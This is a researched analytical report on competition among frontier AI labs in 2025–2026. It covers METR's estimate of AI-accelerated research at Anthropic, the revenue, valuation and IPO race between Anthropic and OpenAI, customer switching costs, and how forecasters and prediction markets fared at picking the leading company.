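The best evidence that the gains have since become large is METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably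 mattered more in late 2025. They saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other labs' models lowers it to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations METR offers for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

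Weaker evidence about individual workers supports the same conclusion. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but Kwa (2026) argued that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output under standard economic assumptions. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree, and the calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

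In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, and they expected a multiple of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. They had reason to be cautious, because METR had already found developers overestimating such gains. In its early 2025 experiment, open-source developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. In a follow-up reported by METR (2026), returning developers were 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower, and new recruits were 4% faster. The true gain may have been much larger, because some of the developers and tasks that stood to benefit most never entered the experiment.

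In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew the boldest conclusion from METR's assessment. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise to 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Assuming no deliberate slowdown, the group now expects that during 2027 a lab will probably have AI systems so good at research that it would rather keep them than its human researchers.

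None of this shows that the leader gains more than its rivals. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and when the acceleration began, OpenAI usually had the best public model. A follower that speeds up may be catching up. If both labs speed up equally, the lead becomes less secure, since doubling the pace of both fits six months of change into three. In the wandering example, the follower's chance of being ahead after three months would rise from 25% to 32%.

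Premise 1 also depends on when a lab releases its models. Once a model is on sale, competitors may be able to use it in their own research or train on its outputs. A lab can protect its head start by keeping the model private, but then it gives up revenue it would have spent on more chips, so the two feedback loops conflict.

The effect may also be small for a small lead. Lifland and colleagues consider a scenario in which AI multiplied the pace of progress by 1.2 in May 2026, before reaching the estimated 1.7 in November. The best public ECI score rose by about twelve points in between, so each point would have added about 0.04 to the multiplier. If the historical pace was 14 points a year, a lab one point ahead would gain about 0.05 points a month on its rival. Its lead would grow by 5% a month and take 14 months to double, and rivals could cancel that growth by copying enough to close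 5% of the gap each month.

That estimate is very rough, and it could soon be too low. Lifland and colleagues think each additional ECI point has recently increased research speed by a larger factor than the one before. If that continues, a lead of two points would be worth much more in 2027 than in 2026. Cotra's point about compute for experiments is a reason the lead could be worth less, because faster researchers eventually have to wait for chips.

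### What an expert panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists about the future of AI. It also surveys superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first and eighth waves of the survey.

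The fourth wave, held between 20 November and 20 December 2025, covered AI's effect on AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the main results. The institute used difficult programming problems as one indicator of whether AI could improve AI. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

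GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately. The set had only 15 problems, so it solved five, and later sets may be harder. But the forecast for 2030 was out of date within weeks of the survey.

Other forecasts, about AI companies' resources and staff, suggested gradual change rather than research that rapidly accelerates itself. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, while the median superforecaster expected 86. Experts also expected the leading AI companies' value per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by then. For three companies with no more than five full-time staff to be worth $10 billion each, the median dates were the end of 2032 among experts and 2033 among superforecasters.

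The panel's caution is weak evidence against such an acceleration, because similar forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. A forecaster who corrected for this bias would expect faster progress in general, but still wouldn't know whether the leader or its rivals would benefit more.

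### How to recognise a gap that feeds on itself

A researcher could in principle estimate the growth rate r directly by checking whether a lab's lead grows more in months when it is already large, but the data are too noisy. With shocks like those in the example and gaps of around four points, an estimate from two years of monthly scores would have a standard error of about nine percentage points a month, which is too large to distinguish 5% monthly growth from none.

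A lead measured in points can also mislead when progress speeds up. If a leader stays two months ahead while the whole field doubles its pace, its lead in points doubles, but the follower still needs two months to reach the leader's current level. The leader is pulling away only if its lead in months is growing as well.

More convincing evidence would come from two labs with similar amounts of compute. The lab with the better model would have to show a larger research speed-up in assessments like METR's, carried out at both companies, and its lead would have to widen over several successive releases. The comparison should include unreleased models, since a lab could be extending its lead in private while public scores stay close. The evidence would be even stronger if the rival had tried to copy the leader's methods and still fallen further behind.

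The 2026 public scores show no such pattern at the top. Anthropic and OpenAI were less than a point apart in June, and by November each had gained about twelve points and they were level.

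## Why the best model does not settle market position

Anthropic and OpenAI were level on the ECI in November 2026, but Anthropic was the larger business. It had overtaken OpenAI in revenue that spring, when OpenAI still held the ECI record. Which company is ahead commercially also depends on the measure. The four in common use are users, share of business spending, revenue run rate and valuation.

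### Four commercial measures

OpenAI leads clearly in users. ChatGPT recently reached a billion a week, according to 凤凰网's *领先优势丧失、上市蒙阴影，OpenAI如何被Anthropic反超？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report from about 1 August. But most of those users pay nothing. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, and by August they were on course to bring in $1 billion a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), or about a dollar per weekly user. Office workers who use Anthropic's business product without writing code spend less than $75 a month on average. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, considers that very little, but even a tenth of it would be far more than a dollar a year.

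Anthropic leads in business spending, with 55% of what businesses spend on language models through an API, the interface that lets a company's own software send requests to a model, according to an estimate by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) reports that this is nearly double OpenAI's share. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has a financial interest in the result. The estimate also leaves out AI that companies sell as part of other products, which matters most for Google.

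A revenue run rate leaves out costs and assumes that customers will keep spending at the recent pace for a full year. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The third-quarter loss was $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50, and excludes $2.6 billion in stock-based pay. Pejic puts OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at 24 times Anthropic's, although the two companies' accounting differs.

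Valuation is the price of the whole company, so it depends on what investors expect over many years, and it can change much faster than the technology. Anthropic's shares rose from about $82 in late November to more than $110 on 1 December, adding roughly half a trillion dollars to its value in a week. Pejic attributes the rise partly to news about the code-breaking abilities of Anthropic's models and partly to a stock index adding the company.

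| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | about $17 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | nearly 50% | about 47% |
| Valuation, November 2026 | $1.25 trillion (private funding round) | about $1.75 trillion (first day of trading) |

The revenue figures and OpenAI's valuation come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives Anthropic's valuation. A week later, Parekh gave a lower valuation for Anthropic of about $1.2 trillion, partly because the share price had fallen and he counted only traded shares.

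Google is missing from the table because its AI lab is part of a much larger company and has no share price of its own. Pejic notes that Google bundles much of its business AI into its office software and cloud services, so its sales don't show up as separate spending on models. Google also earns money when Anthropic does well, because it invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells Claude through its own cloud marketplace. In June 2026 Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

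### Two figures for OpenAI's run rate

In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's revenue run rate was $70 billion. In October, the Financial Times found documents that put it close to $50 billion at the end of September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

The difference comes from how the two companies record sales through cloud providers. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, which keeps $30. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $30 of expenses, while OpenAI, on certain partner sales, records only the $70 it keeps. Both methods are legal and lead to the same profit. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted a direct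 comparison.

The lower figure fits OpenAI's quarterly revenue. If revenue grew steadily at 50% a quarter and totaled $10 billion in the third quarter, the annual rate at the end of September would have been about $49 billion. The same calculation gives about $82 billion for Anthropic, close to the $81 billion that Parekh quoted on 26 November. His figure may therefore also describe September, in which case Anthropic's current rate would be higher.

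Anthropic's run rate is about 60% higher than OpenAI's if each company uses its own method, but only 16% higher if OpenAI's restated figure is right. Parekh also wrote that he expected OpenAI's run rate to reach about $70 billion, which is a forecast and not the September figure. OpenAI itself had given investors a run-rate target in early October (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*).

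Some of Anthropic's revenue is also of doubtful quality. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that between 5% and 7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. Some outside experts think much of this was distillation, so a few customers may have been paying Anthropic to copy its models.

### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

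OpenAI started with an advantage in the coding market, which it later lost. Its reasoning models, released from autumn 2024, were well suited to writing code. But according to 凤凰网's summary, OpenAI had trained them to excel at problems like those in school programming competitions. Building real software is messier and more open-ended. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said it had concentrated instead on real-world tasks that reflected how businesses use AI.

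Anthropic released Claude Code the same month, at first as a research preview. It is a coding agent that can plan a change to a program, write it, test it and correct the errors. OpenAI staff who tried a new version of the company's rival product, Codex, early in 2025 used it less than executives had hoped. After Codex's public release in May, many developers found it slow and awkward, and software engineers moved to Claude Code.

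OpenAI's leaders had other priorities. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had bet that more people would subscribe to ChatGPT as AI became part of their lives. The company was also working on video generation, consumer devices and chips, while fending off Meta's attempts to hire its researchers and repairing its relationship with Microsoft. It used scarce computing power on projects that failed, including the video app Sora. ChatGPT's growth also slowed sharply once Google's chatbot became popular, and OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

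That December, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, a model aimed at coding and other professional work, although some employees had asked for more time to improve it. Over the holidays, programmers in San Francisco spent hours trying out Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's growth over the following months surprised even its own leaders. The private equity firm Blackstone turned down OpenAI's proposal for a joint company to sell AI tools to the businesses Blackstone owns, and chose Anthropic instead. By March, OpenAI employees were asking an executive what would happen to the company's plans to go public if Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's.

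Anthropic's revenue had passed OpenAI's by the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was about $3.4 billion, judging from its later growth, while Anthropic took in about the same amount over the whole second half of that year. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $11.5 billion and OpenAI's was about $6.7 billion. Even if OpenAI's second-quarter figure were adjusted upward by the same proportion as its restated run rate, it would reach only $9.4 billion.

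At the end of May, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than OpenAI, according to Patience's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). OpenAI had hoped to list first. But on 26 October Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, and its shares began trading on 19 November. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027.

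### The capability record over the same months

The ECI would have been a poor guide to these events. The table shows the ECI record holder alongside what was happening in the market. The run rates up to May come from InterCapital, an investment firm.

| Period | ECI record holder | Commercial position |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic's run rate is $9 billion |
| Early in the second quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic's run rate is $30 billion |
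| Late May 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic's run rate is $47 billion, and its valuation passes OpenAI's |
| July to September 2026 | Anthropic until 3 September, then OpenAI | OpenAI's growth recovers to nearly 50% a quarter; Anthropic's falls from more than 140% to 47% |

Anthropic's run rate grew more than fivefold in five months while OpenAI held the record. After Anthropic took the record, its growth slowed and OpenAI's recovered.

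Customers may still have cared about quality. The ECI averages over many subjects, but programmers care about coding. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, compared the two companies' models in June on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, although OpenAI had held the overall record until that month. A forecaster who followed coding tests instead of the ECI would have had a better idea of what businesses were buying.

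A model can do well even on a coding test and still not be what users want. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter to a period when its models were less good in practice. He says that people disliked Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, even though Opus 4.8 had done so well on SWE-bench Pro. He also mentions problems with how Anthropic retains Fable customers' data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol quickly became popular with developers in July.

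OpenAI's recovery was smaller than some coverage suggests. The two companies grew at almost the same rate in the third quarter, so OpenAI stopped falling further behind in percentage terms, but the gap between their quarterly revenues still widened from about $5 billion to $7 billion.

### Why customers stay and why they leave

If customers could switch suppliers with no difficulty, each new best model would take the market within weeks. If switching were very difficult, the first company to sign them up would keep them for years. Anthropic's filing suggests that the difficulty is somewhere in between.

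Little in Anthropic's contracts stops customers from leaving. Usage-based sales made up 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and much of its revenue came without long-term commitments, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue over the first nine months, so losing even one would noticeably reduce its revenue. Customers also change models quickly. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that models Anthropic had released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue.

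But most of those customers were moving from one Claude model to another. Someone who works in Claude Code can use a new Claude model without learning a new tool. Moving to Codex may mean retraining staff, rewriting instructions, repeating security checks and learning how the new model fails. A small advantage on a benchmark may not be worth that trouble, especially if the current supplier is likely to catch up within weeks.

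A lower price may not be enough to make a large company switch providers either. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but Fried reports that these payments were less than 0.1% of their expenses in the third quarter. A rival that charged 40% less would save them less than 0.04% of their expenses. The saving matters more to the manager of a software department, who has a much smaller budget, and to startups whose main expense is AI.

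So far, existing customers have mostly spent more. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of 900%, meaning customers who were already paying a year earlier now spend nine times as much in total, though Lorica cautions that many of them started small. The figure comes from a period of rapid growth, so it is weak evidence of how loyal customers would be to a company whose models had fallen behind.

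Distribution can bring in customers regardless of how a company's models rank on benchmarks. A business that already buys computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft can add Claude through the same account, and these marketplaces provided 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. Anthropic therefore depends on companies that compete with it. OpenAI now has a similar agreement with Amazon. Google can go further by putting its models into a search engine, phones and office software that people already use.

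Reliability also matters, and it depends partly on chips. Franzen reports that Anthropic has at times wanted more computing capacity than cloud providers would supply. A lab short of capacity has to limit how much customers can use, and a business that has built its work around a model may prefer a slightly weaker one that is always available. According to Rijo, Anthropic's filing lists changes to usage limits as a risk, along with invented answers and the withdrawal of older models that customers still rely on.

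### When a cheaper model is good enough

Being best also earns less when a cheaper model can do the job. Suppose the better model completes a task with probability p₁ at a cost of c₁, the cheaper one does so with probability p₂ at a cost of c₂, and a completed task is worth V. The better model is the better buy if:

(p₁ − p₂) × V > c₁ − c₂

If the better model succeeds 95% of the time and costs $2 per task, and the cheaper one succeeds 90% of the time and costs 20 cents, a buyer should pay for the better model only when the task is worth more than $36. If the cheaper model improves to 93%, that threshold rises to $90, so the buyer should switch to it for tasks worth between $36 and $90, even though the other model still succeeds more often.

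Coding agents have been a good business partly because a working change to a program is worth a lot. Lorica adds that companies tend to build more software when it becomes cheaper, whereas an insurer that processes claims faster doesn't get more claims. He expects prices to fall as open-weight models improve and become easier for companies to adapt to their own work. The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers*, from October 2026, suggests that some programmers have already lost interest in paying for the newest models.

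A leading lab can respond by cutting its prices. In the example, reducing the better model's cost from $2 to $1.20 lowers the original threshold from $36 to $20. OpenAI has made what The Straits Times calls aggressive price cuts to win business customers, and Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5 reduced the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Such changes may not show up in list prices. Parekh found that the two companies' top models had the same list price, but labs charge by the token, so a model that needs fewer tokens to finish a job is cheaper to use.

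Price cuts are harder to sustain for a company that is already losing money. Anthropic is also constrained by its commitments to buy computing power, which Lorica estimates at nearly $800 billion. Many of those contracts would be hard to get out of if customers left.

### Accident, decision or predictable result

Anthropic's rise involved some technical luck. Opus 4.5 impressed programmers more than its place on general rankings would suggest. If Anthropic's own leaders didn't expect the growth that followed, outsiders could hardly have predicted its size or timing.

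The choice of product seems to have mattered more. OpenAI had capable reasoning models months before Anthropic did, but trained them for a different kind of programming. It also had more computing power than Anthropic and used some of it for video. Fidji Simo, whom OpenAI hired in 2025 to help prepare for its listing, later said that the company had been distracted by side projects and had fallen behind in both research and products. Altman accepted most of the blame for the year's results. Executives explaining a defeat may overstate the role of strategy, since a strategy is easier to change than a lack of talent. But early use of Codex was weak before the outcome was known, which also suggests that the choice of product mattered.

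OpenAI's response also fits this explanation. It released models for coding and professional work, reorganised its products under its president, Greg Brockman, and hired its first chief revenue officer. Its business sales then doubled in the third quarter of 2026 and now provide more than half of its revenue, according to Brockman. If that share also holds for the third quarter, business customers accounted for at least 75% of the revenue growth. The new models, price cuts and sales effort coincided, though, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

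A simple extrapolation of revenue would have forecast the reversal surprisingly well. Anthropic's run rate was about $87 million in January 2024, $1 billion at the end of that year and $9 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI's was probably about $20 billion by then, judging from its quarterly revenue. A forecaster who expected Anthropic to grow ninefold again in 2026 and OpenAI to triple would have predicted that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in September. On the companies' own accounting, it did so around April.

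Few forecasters would have put much confidence in that calculation, because companies rarely grow ninefold three years in a row. It also looks better in hindsight, since people rarely check the same extrapolation for companies whose growth slowed. Still, a careful forecaster at the end of 2025 could have seen that engineers preferred Claude Code, that businesses would pay for coding agents and that Anthropic was growing about three times as fast as OpenAI. Those facts would have justified giving Anthropic a serious chance of overtaking OpenAI in revenue within a year or so, even though OpenAI had just retaken the ECI record.

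## Forecasting which company will lead

At least one forecaster, FutureSearch, backed Anthropic at the start of 2026, though for the quality of its AI and not for its revenue. It ranked five labs on five factors, with 1 as the best, to predict which would lead at the end of the year.

| Lab | Model quality | Data | Compute | Talent | Research automation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
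| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google had the best average, but FutureSearch picked Anthropic and put Google and OpenAI in a tentative tie for second. FutureSearch gave more weight to talent and research automation because it expected the winner to be the lab that best used AI to speed up its own research.

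FutureSearch didn't say how much more weight it gave them, but Anthropic overtakes Google once those two factors each count more than 1.75 times as much as each of the others. Leaving out data also puts Anthropic ahead, with an average of 2.0 to Google's 2.25. FutureSearch had a reason to discount data, since it thought Anthropic had the best models despite having the least data.

These averages depend heavily on individual rankings, though. FutureSearch called the top three labs effectively tied on model quality, yet ranked OpenAI two places below Anthropic. It also ranked xAI second in compute, while Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 put xAI last of the five, behind OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta in that order. Using Epoch AI's compute order instead turns Google's clear lead into a three-way tie, with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all averaging exactly 2.2. The two orders don't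 measure quite the same thing, because FutureSearch also considered planned data centres and who owned the chips.

### How the forecast turned out

FutureSearch was predicting the quality of a company's AI systems "broadly construed", so the result depends on the measure.

| Measure | Leader in late November 2026 | Was Anthropic the right pick? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Anthropic and OpenAI, tied | Partly |
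| Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index | Anthropic | Yes |
| GDPx, a set of professional tasks | OpenAI | No |
| Arena, a ranking by users' votes | Google | No |

Anthropic was a good pick, but not clearly the right one. FutureSearch was more accurate in placing Meta and xAI at the bottom, since neither led on any of these measures. It was too pessimistic about OpenAI, which it described as trailing in everything except mathematics. OpenAI held the ECI record at the time and kept it until June.

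The reasoning also held up only partly. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic supports the emphasis on research automation. But FutureSearch expected Anthropic to succeed despite having the least compute, and thought the best OpenAI and Anthropic could hope for was not to fall further behind. Anthropic instead increased its spending on compute faster than OpenAI did, so its results don't show how it would have done without the extra compute.

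### Scoring a forecast

FutureSearch gave no probabilities, so it might have been 40% sure of Anthropic or 90% sure. When a forecaster does give them, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the forecast gives company i, and oᵢ is 1 if that company led and 0 if it didn't. The score runs from 0 for a forecast that was certain and correct to 2 for one that was certain and wrong.

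Suppose a forecaster gives three companies 50%, 30% and 20% chances of leading. If the favourite wins, the score is (1 − 0.5)² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If the second company wins, the score is 0.78, and if the third wins, it is 0.98. Giving each company a one-in-three chance scores 0.67 whoever wins.

A single correct pick, including FutureSearch's, is weak evidence of a good method. If 50%, 30% and 20% are the true probabilities, that forecast will average 0.62, only slightly better than 0.67. A forecaster would need about 115 independent questions of this kind before the average advantage was twice its standard error, and forecasts of the leading AI company provide far fewer.

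### What prediction markets measure

Prediction markets provide further forecasts, with probabilities. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a chance of roughly 70%. The two largest exchanges, Polymarket and Kalshi, settle their main questions about the best AI model using Arena's text leaderboard. Visitors to the Arena website compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores.

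Small differences in those scores can decide a market. On 24 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,539 points and its Gemini 4 Argon had 1,528, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). On the usual scale for these scores, an 11-point lead means people would prefer Carbon in about 52% of direct comparisons.

Both exchanges use the leaderboard without Arena's correction for the length and formatting of answers, but they break ties differently. For the end of December 2026, Kalshi checks at 10 a.m. Eastern time and Polymarket checks two hours later. Kalshi starts with a ranking in which models can share first place if their scores are statistically too close to separate, then breaks ties by score, number of votes and release date, in that order. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* shows that Polymarket uses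 alphabetical order if the leading companies' scores are exactly equal. Anthropic would therefore win an exact tie with Google or OpenAI.

The exchanges' monthly markets also differ in that Polymarket's traders choose a company, while Kalshi's choose a particular model. In three of the fifteen months from August 2025 to October 2026, every model listed on Kalshi lost.

Google won the first six of those months on Polymarket, Anthropic won the next eight, and Google won in October. OpenAI won none of them, although it held the ECI record at nine of the thirteen month-ends up to August 2026. The ECI and Arena had the same company in first place at only four of those month-ends, so a forecaster who correctly predicted the ECI leader month after month could still have lost money on Polymarket.

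The company leading Arena was still first three months later in 8 of 12 cases, but six months later in only 2 of 9. The cases overlap and include only two changes of leader, so another fifteen-month period could look quite different.

### How well the prices did

The longest-range forecast is from the first week of January 2025, when Polymarket's prices for the end of that year were 36% for Google, 33% for OpenAI, 12% for xAI and 10% for Anthropic. PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?* records that Google won. Around the end of 2025, Polymarket's *Which company has the best AI model end of March?* (2025) had Google at 79%, xAI at 10.3%, OpenAI at 5.5% and Anthropic, which won, at 3.6%.

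In March 2026, PredictMarketCap listed Anthropic as having a 57% chance of ranking first at the end of June, and Anthropic did rank first. On 13 October, Google had a 70% chance of ranking first at the end of that month, according to *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (2026), a Taiwanese news report by 商傳媒. Anthropic had a 23% chance, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI less than 1%.

| Deadline | Date of prices | Favourite | Winner's price | Brier score |
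|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | January 2025 | Google, 36% | Google, 36% | 0.54 |
| End of March 2026 | Around the end of 2025 | Google, 79% | Anthropic, 3.6% | 1.57 |
| End of June 2026 | March 2026 | Anthropic, 57% | Anthropic, 57% | 0.37 |
| End of October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | Google, 70% | Google, 70% | 0.14 |

The March 2026 prices for June add up to more than 100%, so they were scaled down before scoring. Someone who gave four companies 25% each would have scored 0.75 every time. The traders beat that score in three cases, but their confidence in Google at the end of 2025 put them further behind it than they were ahead in any other case. Longer forecasts can score better than shorter ones. The twelve-month forecast did much better than the one made about three months ahead, because traders had spread their bets.

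That failure fits a pattern in which traders put too much weight on the newest impressive model. Kubinec, in *Prediction markets*, followed the prices through 2025. When Kalshi's market for the end of that year opened in November 2024, traders favoured ChatGPT. The implied chance of a Chinese model finishing first rose above 40% after DeepSeek released R1, but fell to about 2% by the end of the year. xAI's Grok reached 35% for two weeks in March, around the release of Grok 3, and then fell behind. Gemini 3 made Google the strong favourite for 2026 as well. In late December, traders gave Google a 65% chance of being first at the end of June, but Anthropic had overtaken it by February.

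Reacting to a new model makes sense when the deadline is close. Gemini's price for the end of 2025 rose above 91% after Gemini 3 came out, with about six weeks left, and Google won. The mistake was expecting Google's lead to last through several more rounds of releases.

Prices for the end of 2026 moved in the same way. In February, Octagon AI listed Gemini as Kalshi's favourite at 48%, and its own forecast was 47.1%. By April, Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?* had Claude at 51%, and in May Prediction Hunt's *Best AI at the end of 2026?* had it at 59%. In June, Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* had Anthropic at 67%, Google at 15% and OpenAI at 11%. But Google was back in first place on Arena in November. If it is still there on 31 December, the June prices will score about 1.18 and February's at most 0.43, which would mean that four more months of information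 made the forecast much worse.

Some of these prices come from very little trading. Traders had exchanged only $11,618 in Polymarket's year-end market when Anthropic's price was 67%. One of Kubinec's reasons for doubt was that, late in 2025, traders gave Anthropic a 36% chance and OpenAI a 29% chance of being bought within about a year, even though few buyers could have afforded either.

### Easier questions and missing companies

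A company is much more likely to lead at some point in a year than on the last day of that year. Under Kalshi's *TOPAI* contract terms, a company wins if it is alone in first place at 10 a.m. on any day before the deadline. In June 2026, Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?* gave OpenAI a 51% chance of being first at some point in 2026, nearly five times its chance on Polymarket of being first at the end of the year. Meta's chances were 28% for some point in the year and about 1% for the end.

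If the gap between two closely matched labs changes at random, the follower is only about twice as likely to take the lead at some point as to be ahead at the end. A bigger ratio makes sense if traders expected any lead by OpenAI or Meta to be short. But the prices come from different exchanges with slightly different rules, and one of the markets was very small, so the comparison is rough.

Forecasts also need to allow for companies that aren't on the list. Another Kalshi market is on which company's model will have the best average on LiveBench's coding tests at the end of 2026. In June, Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model at the end of 2026?* had Anthropic at 62%, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 6%.

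Kalshi traders still gave Anthropic close to a 60% chance in late August, when Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 points and OpenAI's best model had 83.94. But a panel of eight gave median forecasts of 36.7% for OpenAI and 35.0% for Anthropic, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Seven of the eight thought the most likely upset was OpenAI releasing a version of GPT-5.6 specialised for coding. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance to companies with no contract on Kalshi, and if one of them wins, all nine contracts pay nothing. One such company, Abacus.AI, was already fifth with a modified version of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

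Some traders may know more than the public. Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that a few accounts bet on OpenAI releasing a new language model by 13 December 2025. GPT-5.2 came out two days before the deadline, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them, though they may just have guessed well. Kalshi bans trading on private information, but Google and Anthropic have run internal markets where employees bet play money on when projects will finish.

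### Earlier predictions of winners

A Google engineer made one of the best-known early predictions in an internal memo that leaked in May 2023. The engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage and that open-source developers would outcompete both. The engineer named Meta as the clear winner because so many developers were building on its LLaMA model. The engineer was right that competitors could catch OpenAI, though GPT-4 kept its lead for most of another year. However, the companies that caught up were Anthropic and Google, which kept their best models closed. Open-weight models have stayed months behind, and Meta has never held the ECI record.

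At the end of 2025, Toews predicted in *10 AI Predictions For 2026* that Anthropic would go public in 2026 and OpenAI would not. He argued that both companies needed so much money that they would have to turn to the stock market. By their own projections, Anthropic would use up nearly $20 billion before becoming profitable, and OpenAI roughly $150 billion. Toews was right about both, although his argument explains Anthropic's decision better than OpenAI's delay. He also predicted that Sam Altman would step aside as OpenAI's chief executive in 2026, but this had not happened by early December. Five of his ten predictions for 2025 came true.

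People who follow AI closely are often overconfident. Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answers to 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On a question about programming contests, the ranges differed so much that no possible answer could fall inside more than half of them. The other questions showed similar overconfidence. At least a few people were 90% sure that the most valuable AI labs would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion, but Anthropic and OpenAI were each worth more than $1 trillion by November 2026.

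Confident predictions for the next few years already conflict. On 26 November 2026, Parekh called the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later, Pejic called AI a two-horse race between Anthropic and Google.

Parekh mostly compared the companies as they stood. Besides their level scores and equal prices, he noted that Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion on compute against OpenAI's $750 billion. Pejic considered who could keep paying in the future. He argued that OpenAI's losses would make it hard to sell shares at a good price, while Google owns its chips, cloud services, models and the products that bring AI to consumers. Anthropic had just raised $107 billion from its stock-market listing and a private share sale.

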